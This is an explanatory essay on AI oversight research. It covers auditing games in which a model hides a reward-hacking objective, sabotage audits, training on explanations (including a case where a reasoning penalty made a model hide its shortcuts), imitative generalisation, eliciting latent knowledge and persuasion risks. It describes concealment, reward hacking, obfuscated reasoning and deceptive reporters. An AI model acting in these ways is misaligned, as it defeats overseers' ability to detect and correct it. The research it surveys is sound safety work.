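The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes. It also exploited the other five, and new ones described in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained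 it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, they had to explain its odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | What the team could use | Total hours of work | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | The same | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
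| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The hours given for the successful teams run until they discovered that the model knew about the supposed mistakes. A researcher in Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features responded to text about biased reward models, which led the team straight to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, as though the model were writing private notes, and noticed that the answers kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study.

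These successes depended heavily on the training data. Only one document in 10,000 was about the supposed mistakes, but those documents stated the answer plainly. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the autoencoder in Team 1's solution, although the autoencoder did better in some other searches. They acknowledge that the contest may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data. If a model had picked up its objective from thousands of small hints, teams would have no such document to find.

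Team 4 came close several times. It found, for instance, that the model rated its own sycophancy (its tendency to please) at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. Marks and colleagues thought the team faced a very large number of possible explanations. Without the training data, the team couldn't even rule out that someone had trained the model on each odd habit separately.

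A menu of explanations would have helped Team 4 a great deal. When the organisers asked the model directly about the invented Oxford study, it described the study and listed all 52 mistakes. Anyone who had seen "it exploits known errors in reward models" among a handful of candidates could therefore have confirmed it in minutes with a few questions, but Team 4 did not think of it in more than 70 hours. Someone would first have had to put that explanation on the menu, though, and only the people who had trained the model could have done so with confidence.

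Researchers have since made such exercises easier to repeat. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model with the same hidden objective. Anthropic's *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it won't admit to when asked. An auditor with the list of 14 would need at most 3.8 bits of information to identify a model's behaviour, but one without it would face the same open-ended search as Team 4.

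Deciding whether a model is safe can be easier than explaining what is wrong with it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated auditing agent together examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair flagged all three saboteurs and neither of the harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. But these saboteurs had no training in concealment, unlike the model that defeated Team 4.

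## Does correcting explanations work better than correcting answers?

Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses pneumonia, but does so because it recognises a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Someone who corrects only its answers would have nothing to change, because the diagnosis is right. Correcting its explanation by marking the tag as irrelevant could teach the classifier to ignore the tag, which more correct diagnoses from that hospital could not do.

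### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built such corrections into the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. A person marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that shouldn't matter. The loss is

Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

*n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the possible answers and *j* over the parts of the input. The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y* is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the model assigns. The last sum discourages large weights θ. The middle sum contains the person's corrections. *A* is 1 for each part of the input that someone marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is an input gradient, which measures how sharply the model's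 output changes when a part of the input changes. The loss therefore rises when the model is sensitive to a marked part. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two sums count.

A model with two inputs, a shadow on the lung and the hospital's tag, shows the effect. In training, the two always appear together. If the model gives each a weight of 1.1, an X-ray with both gets a 90% probability of pneumonia. It gets the same probability if the shadow's weight is 2.2 and the tag's is zero, so correcting answers can't distinguish the two versions. This model's gradient for the tag is (1 − 2*p*) times the tag's weight, where *p* is the probability of pneumonia. The square of that gradient is 0.77 in the first version and zero in the second, so training with the penalty favours the second.

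Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed which digit it was in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the normal level.

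Another test used small coloured images that could be sorted into two classes by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule, and 50 marked images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training batch included them. Extra labels could not have done this, because each image had the same label under either rule.

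When nobody knows which cue is wrong, the same penalty can produce several networks for an expert to inspect and choose from. The program trains one network, marks whatever that network relied on most as irrelevant, trains another, and repeats. On the coloured images, the second network learned the other rule and the third did no better than guessing, which suggests there were no more rules to find.

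The researchers had planted the misleading cues themselves, so they could mark them without error. They also had to decide how strongly to penalise wrong reasons. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data with the same misleading cue would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons about equal.

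### Correcting explanations as the model learns

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a loop that they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. The program picks an example that it expects to be informative.
2. It shows a person the model's answer and a LIME explanation that highlights the parts that mattered most.
3. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
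4. For each marked part, the program adds copies of the example in which that part is different and the answer is the same.
5. The model trains again with the new examples.

For the X-ray, the program would add copies with different tags, all still labelled as pneumonia. On clothing photographs with misleading squares in the corners, a network without corrections was right 48% of the time. Adding one altered copy of every training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding several raised it slightly above the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved.

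Corrections don't help every kind of model. On the coloured images, a simple classifier designed to use few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. A similar classifier that tends to spread its weights over many features barely changed, because it could keep using both rules.

A simulated person supplied all these corrections and never missed an irrelevant part. The only real people involved were 17 students, who were told a rule and then watched a model learn to classify tiny images by it. They saw three sessions, and in each the model gave the same answers, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

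| Explanations in the session | Thought it had learned to classify correctly | Thought it had learned the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| Eventually highlighted the right pixels | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Never settled on the right pixels | 5 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

The students responded sensibly to the explanations but didn't correct any. Better evidence that people can correct explanations comes from the LIME experiments, where crowd workers improved a text classifier by marking words for it to ignore.

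### Asking people for their reasons

When the aim is to learn a reward function, the useful reasons come from the person. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a game about gathering mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The person chooses the better of two mushrooms, says which has the better colour, smell and so on, and describes what mattered to the choice. Training gives equal weight to predicting the choices between mushrooms and the comparisons of their features.

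The program gets extra data from what people leave out. If someone mentions only colour and smell, the program treats the other four features as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the values of one or more of those four between the two mushrooms and keeps the original answer. There are 15 ways to do this, so one comparison can become 16.

This can go wrong when someone leaves out a reason that would have mattered in a closer choice. Suppose Alice would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye. She chooses a $6 daytime flight over an $8 red-eye and explains that it was cheaper. The program swaps the times and records that she prefers a $6 red-eye to an $8 daytime flight. This is false, because the $6 fare plus the $3 she would pay to avoid a red-eye comes to $9, which is more than the $8 daytime fare. Alice's explanation was true, but asking her directly about the second pair would have avoided the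 error.

In simulations, Peng and colleagues' method learned more accurate reward functions than ordinary comparisons did, and from fewer pairs, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task where real people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

They then ran the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and again their method learned the most accurate rewards. Participants who judged every feature took longer and found it harder to express their preferences than those who only compared mushrooms. Participants who also described what mattered did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer, which is surprising because they had more to do. With such small groups, differences between the people could explain this.

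The comparison also favours the method because it counts pairs of mushrooms rather than answers. Someone who judges six features as well as the whole mushroom answers seven questions about each pair, so some of the advantage comes from collecting more answers. Participants were also given reward functions by the researchers, so they could look up the reasons they had to report, which is easier than working out why they like something.

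### Feedback in sentences

Written comments are another way to get more from each answer. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested them with 26 people and an agent on a grid. The people could see a target path that the agent couldn't. After each attempt, they wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet", which a language model turned into rewards for particular squares.

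After four rounds, people who had instructions on how to phrase their comments had taught the agent more than people who chose between two routes. In the early rounds, their comments worked better than giving the agent the true reward for every square it had visited. Unlike a score for its past route, a comment can direct the agent to a square it has never visited. Without instructions, people sometimes mentioned things that the language model had no information about, such as the star at the end of the path.

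A choice between two routes supplies at most one bit of information, while a comment that marks five squares as right or wrong can supply up to five. But these comments mostly described where the agent should go and seldom why, so the experiment supports detailed feedback more than feedback about reasons. Unlike a list of squares, a reason such as "Don't cross the flower bed, because you'll crush the flowers" could guide a robot in other gardens.

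### Explaining the question to the person

Explanations can also help the person who answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues separated the effect of aiming a robot's questions at neglected features from the effect of explaining the questions. Each of the 12 participants tried all four combinations.

Participants taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee by choosing one movement from each pair. Each combination included two tasks with ten questions each. The robot had learned nothing reliable about keeping away from a laptop in one task, and from a person in the other. In the explanation, which came before the questions, participants were told that the robot was uncertain about that distance and were asked to focus on it.

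| Questions | Improvement in the learned reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (baseline) | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Aimed at the neglected feature | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard, with explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Aimed, with explanation | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The improvement is the average gain over standard questions, divided by how much that gain varied between participants. A higher number can mean a larger gain, a more consistent one, or both. Aiming and explaining worked best together, and neither alone was significantly better than the other.

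People's experience depended almost entirely on the explanations, which made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and lowered the workload. Aiming the questions had no significant effect on any of these ratings, so people taught the robot more without noticing that the questions had improved. Explanations did not make participants feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. The differences in rank weren't significant either, and one participant preferred to balance the features without being told where to look.

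The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from the laptop and the person. Once the explanation mentioned the laptop, a participant could do well by picking the movement that stayed further from it. The study shows that explanations help people apply a goal they already have, but they may help less when someone hasn't decided how close is too close.

Aiming the questions also helped without explanations, improving the robot's performance in simulations by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The researchers then ran some of the learned movements on a real robot arm holding a knife. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the robot carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten standard questions to a simulated person than after ten aimed ones.

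Answering explained questions was also physically easier than correcting the robot's behaviour by hand. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who moved a robot's arm to give new demonstrations. Total workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

### When training changes only the explanation

The main objection to correcting a model's explanations is that the model may learn to give different explanations without changing its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this at Google. Google doesn't normally penalise the reasoning its models write out before they answer, but in one training run a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took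 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If the shortcuts themselves increased by as much, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 unmentioned), there were 126 at the end (46 unmentioned). In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

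It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted passage compares the two runs only on what the model wrote. This was also a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to read. But anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving.

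Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out that written reasoning can be incomplete even without such an accident. Training can also make it more complete. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a round-up of research papers, describes a method that teaches models to acknowledge reward hacking in their reasoning, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. This method rewards disclosure, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged it. A model trained this way can still take shortcuts, but a person has a chance to notice them.

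### Explanations that depend on the computation

Ross and colleagues also penalised explanations, yet their network's behaviour improved. Their explanations were input gradients, which are properties of the function that produces the answers. A network can't reduce its gradient for a grey square without changing how its output responds to that square, at least for similar inputs. Written reasoning is a separate output, so a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. If the penalty depends only on the text, the model can avoid it this way.

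The connection is probably closer when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. The same round-up reports that monitoring the reasoning remains effective on tasks that require several steps. Many shortcuts, such as copying an expected result into the code, need only one step, and a model can take it without writing about it.

An explanation can be tied to the network's computation and still be incomplete. A gradient describes only what happens close to a given example. The grey squares had just ten shades in training, one for each digit. A network's output could stay constant near each shade but differ between shades. Its gradient for the square would then be zero on every training image, even though it still read the digit from the square. The recovery in test accuracy shows that the network in the experiment didn't do this, but the loss function doesn't rule it out. Gradients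 for single pixels are also hard for people to interpret, so people may have the most trouble correcting the explanations that are hardest to fake.

LIME's explanations fall between gradients and written reasoning, because they are based on the model's own answers but can miss things. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, and trained a network that relied on both. The gradients showed this, but LIME's explanation named only a single tumour measurement, so someone correcting it would have had no reason to object to the network's use of the flower measurements.

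Teso and Kersting's loop is still fairly safe because it never rewards the model for a better-looking explanation. It turns the person's correction into new examples and trains the model on its answers to them. If LIME misses a cue, the model may go on using it, but the training doesn't reward hiding it. Removing a rejected feature from inside the model has the same advantage, since it changes what the model can use to produce an answer.

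Developers could treat objections to written reasoning in the same way. If a model writes that it approved a loan because of the applicant's postcode and a person objects, the developer can leave the explanation alone and train the model to give the same answer to pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. This works when the developer can change one feature without changing anything else. Peng and colleagues point out that this is difficult with features of text such as toxicity, because rewriting an answer to make it less toxic usually changes other things about it.

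## Can people choose well when the machine knows more than they do?

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether the rule behind it is sensible. In 2020, the AI researcher Paul Christiano based a proposal called "learning the prior" on this idea. A machine works through more data than anyone could read and looks for an explanation that people find plausible and can use to make good predictions. In 2021, Beth Barnes described a simpler version called "imitative generalisation".

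### A guidebook to dogs

Barnes explained the method on the podcast AXRP with an example about labelling photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have one labelled collection, in which every husky happens to be on snow, and need to label a new one, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first collection might learn to recognise snow and then mislabel the huskies on grass.

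In imitative generalisation, the machine instead writes a guidebook, *z*, that people can use to label photographs themselves:

1. People judge how plausible a guidebook is before they take the labelled photographs into account.
2. They assume that the guidebook is right and estimate how probable each label in the first collection is.
3. The machine searches for the guidebook with the highest score.
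4. People use that guidebook to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. A model learns to imitate their labels, then labels the rest.

The score is

log prior(*z*) + Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

where prior(*z*) is the plausibility from step 1, *x*ᵢ is a photograph, *y*ᵢ is its label, and *p* is the probability from step 2. By Bayes' rule, the guidebook with the highest score is the one people would consider most probable if they could take in the whole labelled collection. Nobody has time to check every draft against every photograph, so models learn to predict the judgements in the first two steps.

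The table compares four guidebooks using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Content of the guidebook | Prior plausibility | Probability people give each correct label | Score with 100 photographs | Score with 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | −12.0 | −58.2 |
| Huskies are dogs on snow | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | −14.8 | −23.9 |
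| Huskies are heavy dogs with drooping ears | 1 in 100 | 60% | −55.7 | −515.4 |
| Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and in this collection they are all on snow | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | −12.5 | −21.6 |

With 100 photographs, the simple wolf description wins. The snow rule fits the labels better, because snow is easy to recognise, but people find it far less plausible. With 1,000 photographs, the snow rule's better fit outweighs people's doubts, and it overtakes the wolf description. The last guidebook beats both, because it treats the snow as a coincidence and still describes the dog. People's common sense protects them only if the search finds a sensible guidebook that fits about as well as the shortcut.

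The guidebook about drooping ears is the most plausible of the four, perhaps because it is well written, but people who use it get many labels wrong. So the score depends on people's predictions as well as on how convincing the guidebook sounds. If the machine made the predictions and people judged only its explanations, the explanations could sound sensible but have nothing to do with how the machine reached its answers.

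The final model only imitates people on photographs like those it will label, so the step from snow to grass depends on human judgement. The model could still fail in rare cases. Suppose a model doing more consequential work learns from *N* human answers and then gives 10*N* of its own, and that on each question, in training or in use, it has a 1 in 10*N* chance of giving a disastrous answer. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

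### Poor judgement and unreadable guidebooks

People are bad at assigning probabilities, even to simple statements, but their estimates may not have to be very accurate. With 100 photographs, the wolf description beats the snow rule as long as people consider it at least 62 times as plausible. People can also compare guidebooks in pairs, with help from AI assistants, instead of giving each a number. In subjects where the truth is strange, such as quantum physics, people might find the right guidebook implausible, but enough data would outweigh their doubts, as it did for the snow rule.

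Size is a harder problem, because a guidebook may have to contain about as much information as a large network to compete with it. Barnes gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing out everything it has learned as text would be extremely inefficient, and people wouldn't understand the result. A guidebook could also contain only an instruction to copy a large network's output. That would fit the labels perfectly, but people would again have to trust the network. They can rate the instruction as implausible, but then they need a readable guidebook that fits the labels nearly as well.

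People may be able to use a guidebook without reading all of it. To label one photograph, they need only the pages about similar dogs. Two AI systems could debate what the guidebook implies and quote the relevant passages. Judging whether the whole guidebook is plausible is much harder, because its plausibility depends on everything in it.

The guidebook could also be a network with a written annotation for each part. People would discover some wrong annotations by using them. If a part is annotated "pointy ears" but responds to boats, people who rely on the annotation will mislabel dogs and the score will fall. But if a part that responds to snow is annotated "husky", people will still label every training photograph correctly. To catch this mistake, they have to notice that the part takes no information from the parts for fur and ears. SHIFT required similar judgements about features. Barnes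 told AXRP in 2021 that she knew of no version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work in practice.

### Judging a guidebook a few statements at a time

In *Learning the smooth prior*, most of which he wrote in 2021, DeepMind safety researcher Geoffrey Irving examined the problem of judging a whole guidebook. Suppose people are 90% sure that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. They will be about 90% sure that this statement and three paraphrases of it are all true, because the four are almost certain to be true or false together. If they are also 90% sure that tomatoes are usually red, the probability that all five statements are true is about 81%. But someone who treated 100 paraphrases of the husky statement as independent would put the probability that all of them are true at about 1 in 38,000.

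Sorting the statements into groups of paraphrases doesn't fully solve this, because a language model could produce a long series of statements that moves gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no obvious place to divide them.

People usually manage by considering a few statements at a time. Irving hoped that a program could work out the plausibility of the whole from people's judgements of small groups, but this can fail. Suppose someone has rolled a four-sided die:

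| Statements about the roll | Probability of each | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Someone who judged the statements only one at a time or in pairs couldn't tell that the second set is impossible. A machine could use this to defend an inconsistent guidebook.

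Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that two AI debaters could keep dividing the guidebook in half until they disagreed about a single sentence, which a person could then judge. Irving objected that this method also assumes small groups are enough. Shah agreed that the person would need further debate to judge a sentence in light of the whole guidebook. He also suggested using larger groups as AI systems become more capable. Irving thought safety margins might cover the remaining errors, as long as researchers understood when the assumption fails.

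### What is true and what people would believe

Even a guidebook that predicts everything correctly might not answer the question people care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to a video people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor would probably have to take the theft into account to predict that video, so its internal activity should contain information about the theft.

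The researchers want to extract that information with a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. People train it on cases where they are sure of the right answer. But this training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

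| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hid the theft with a picture, which later tore | A torn picture | No | No |
| A thief hid the theft with a perfect picture | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last row is a disagreement case, and a person who watched that video would give the wrong answer. In CoinRun, a disagreement case would help a person choose the right goal, but here it would lead them to choose the human simulator. Describing the two reporters in words doesn't help much either, because anyone would prefer the one that reports the truth but still wouldn't know which kind they had trained.

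One workaround Christiano and colleagues considered was to have a trusted person stage thefts that fool other people and then label them correctly. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best possible human viewer, who would still miss a theft that depended on physics no human understands.

Imitative generalisation could help by giving people a better description of how the vault works. But the best description might not use familiar concepts. If it predicts the video from the positions of atoms, or from quantities people have no words for, they may be able to use it without knowing which part refers to the diamond. The researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

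They also considered penalising complicated reporters, since looking up a fact sounds simpler than simulating a person. However, translating the predictor's knowledge can become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a person stays fixed. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). One went to Sam Marks, who later helped develop SHIFT, for the idea that training could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal activity has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts up the picture faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator would answer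 similarly for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator would switch from "No" to "Yes". The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a small change inside the predictor but could represent a huge change in the world.

Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. True answers should contain more useful information than guesses about what people believe. But a human simulator could pass extra information to the other AI through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't settle.

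These counterexamples show that each method would fail with some conceivable predictor, not that it would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case because they wanted methods that would still work with AI systems far more capable than people.

Inspecting a model's internal features may not avoid the problem. Marks acknowledged in 2024 that SHIFT would probably fail if one model judged statements by whether they were true and another by whether smart people would believe them. Someone would then have to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart people", which might be as hard as telling the two models apart. He was more hopeful about the vault, because a model that judges by the video has to use features about the camera, and those should be easier to recognise as suspicious.

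### Allowing for what the person believed

If people can't see everything that happened, a program could take account of what they thought they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave the hand good grades when it was only in front of the ball. A program that took account of their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could infer that they liked grasping, and would not reward the hand for hovering.

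In a simplified version of their model, the person's grade is

Σ *b*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where *b*ⱼ is how strongly the person believes feature *j* is present and *r*ⱼ is how much they value it. The program uses the grades and beliefs to work out the values *r*. To find what a behaviour is really worth to the person, it then replaces *b* with *t*, the features that are actually present.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns computer code with security flaws. Suppose a person values working code at 2 and a flaw at −5:

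| Code | What it contains | What the person believes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code | It works | 2 |
| B | Working code with a hidden flaw | It works | 2 |
| C | Working code with an obvious flaw | It works but has a flaw | −3 |

A program that assumed the person had noticed everything would infer from A and B alone that flaws don't matter, but one given the person's beliefs would infer nothing about flaws from those two grades. With C added, the second program could calculate that a flaw is worth −5, and therefore that B is really worth −3 to the person who gave it 2.

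This works only if people notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, though they can miss individual flaws. If nobody ever spotted a security flaw, the grades would be consistent with people placing any value on security flaws, including a positive one.

The program also needs to know what is true and what the person believed. Lang and Forré suggest getting the truth from the internal activity of a very capable model. They suggest getting the person's beliefs by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They consider this the most speculative part of their plan, since a prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity in the same way. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later.

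A similar correction could help when people choose among interpretations. If a program detected that someone had missed a minus sign in a reward function, it could count their choice as support for the function they thought they were reading.

### Candidates written to be chosen

If developers reward a program each time a person picks its candidate, the program can earn more reward by proposing better candidates or by describing them more persuasively. Persuasive wording may be easier to produce.

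In the formula for Alice's choices, with β = 1, a person choosing between two candidates that differ by 1 point picks the better one 73% of the time. If persuasive wording makes the worse candidate seem 2 points better than it is, this falls to 27%. Imitative generalisation has the same weakness in its first step. If clever wording raised the plausibility of the snow rule from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, that rule would have the highest score with 100 photographs.

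In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from data on people persuading one another. Even small models became significantly more persuasive in these environments after reinforcement learning.

In an experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had incentives to succeed, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Quiz takers became more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. It became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not, so people who regularly use the same system may become harder to persuade. But today's models are much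 more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that factors that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive strategy, prompting a model to use information, lowered the share of its claims that were accurate, especially for the most persuasive models. Larger models were more accurate when the researchers kept the final stage of training the same, so greater capability doesn't seem to cause the problem by itself. A candidate interpretation with a long list of supporting facts could therefore be both more convincing and less reliable.

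### Choices that people don't remember

Asking people to confirm or explain a choice may not catch mistakes, because of an effect called choice blindness. People often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected, and may even give reasons for preferring the rejected one. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 annotators compared pairs of AI answers. Each annotator had four choices swapped, and 39 of the 50 detected none of the swaps.

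Some explanations matched the swapped answer, so the annotators were justifying a choice they hadn't made. Others matched the original choice, which suggests the annotators remembered something about it even though they didn't report the swap. Nine annotators who had detected no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. People may therefore fail to report swaps even when they know swaps can happen.

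The experiment suggests that if a program recorded the wrong choice, or reworded a candidate after someone had chosen it, that person might approve the result and explain why they liked it. It doesn't show that people's original choices were poor. People would probably be more careful when choosing a goal for their own robot than when comparing unfamiliar pieces of text, but a record of the exact candidate they chose would still be a better safeguard than their memory.

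### Defences against persuasive wording

Developers could train a second program to propose and defend a rival candidate. If both candidates gained 2 points from persuasive wording, the effects would cancel out and the person would again pick the better one 73% of the time. Each program would also have an incentive to point out flaws in the other's candidate. Lang and Forré cite research in which training AI debaters to be persuasive made human judges better at identifying the truth, and a study in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. But this works only if people can recognise a flaw once a program points it out, and both programs may miss the same flaw.

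Disagreement cases give people something to judge besides the wording. However well a program defends the snow rule, a photograph of a husky on grass should make most people doubt it. But when the video of the vault looks perfect, a person would need evidence from outside the video, perhaps from going in to look at the diamond. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool those too.

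The most direct defence is to reward the program for how accurately people can predict using its candidate, rather than for being chosen. Developers can give people a candidate and ask them to use it to predict the labels of cases the program hasn't seen. The guidebook about drooping ears would do badly on this test however well it was written.

But the snow rule would pass if all the huskies in the test photographs were also on snow, so the test needs photographs from other places or seasons. A test for the vault would need recordings of thefts that nobody noticed at the time, labelled using other evidence, such as a jeweller's later discovery that the diamond was fake.
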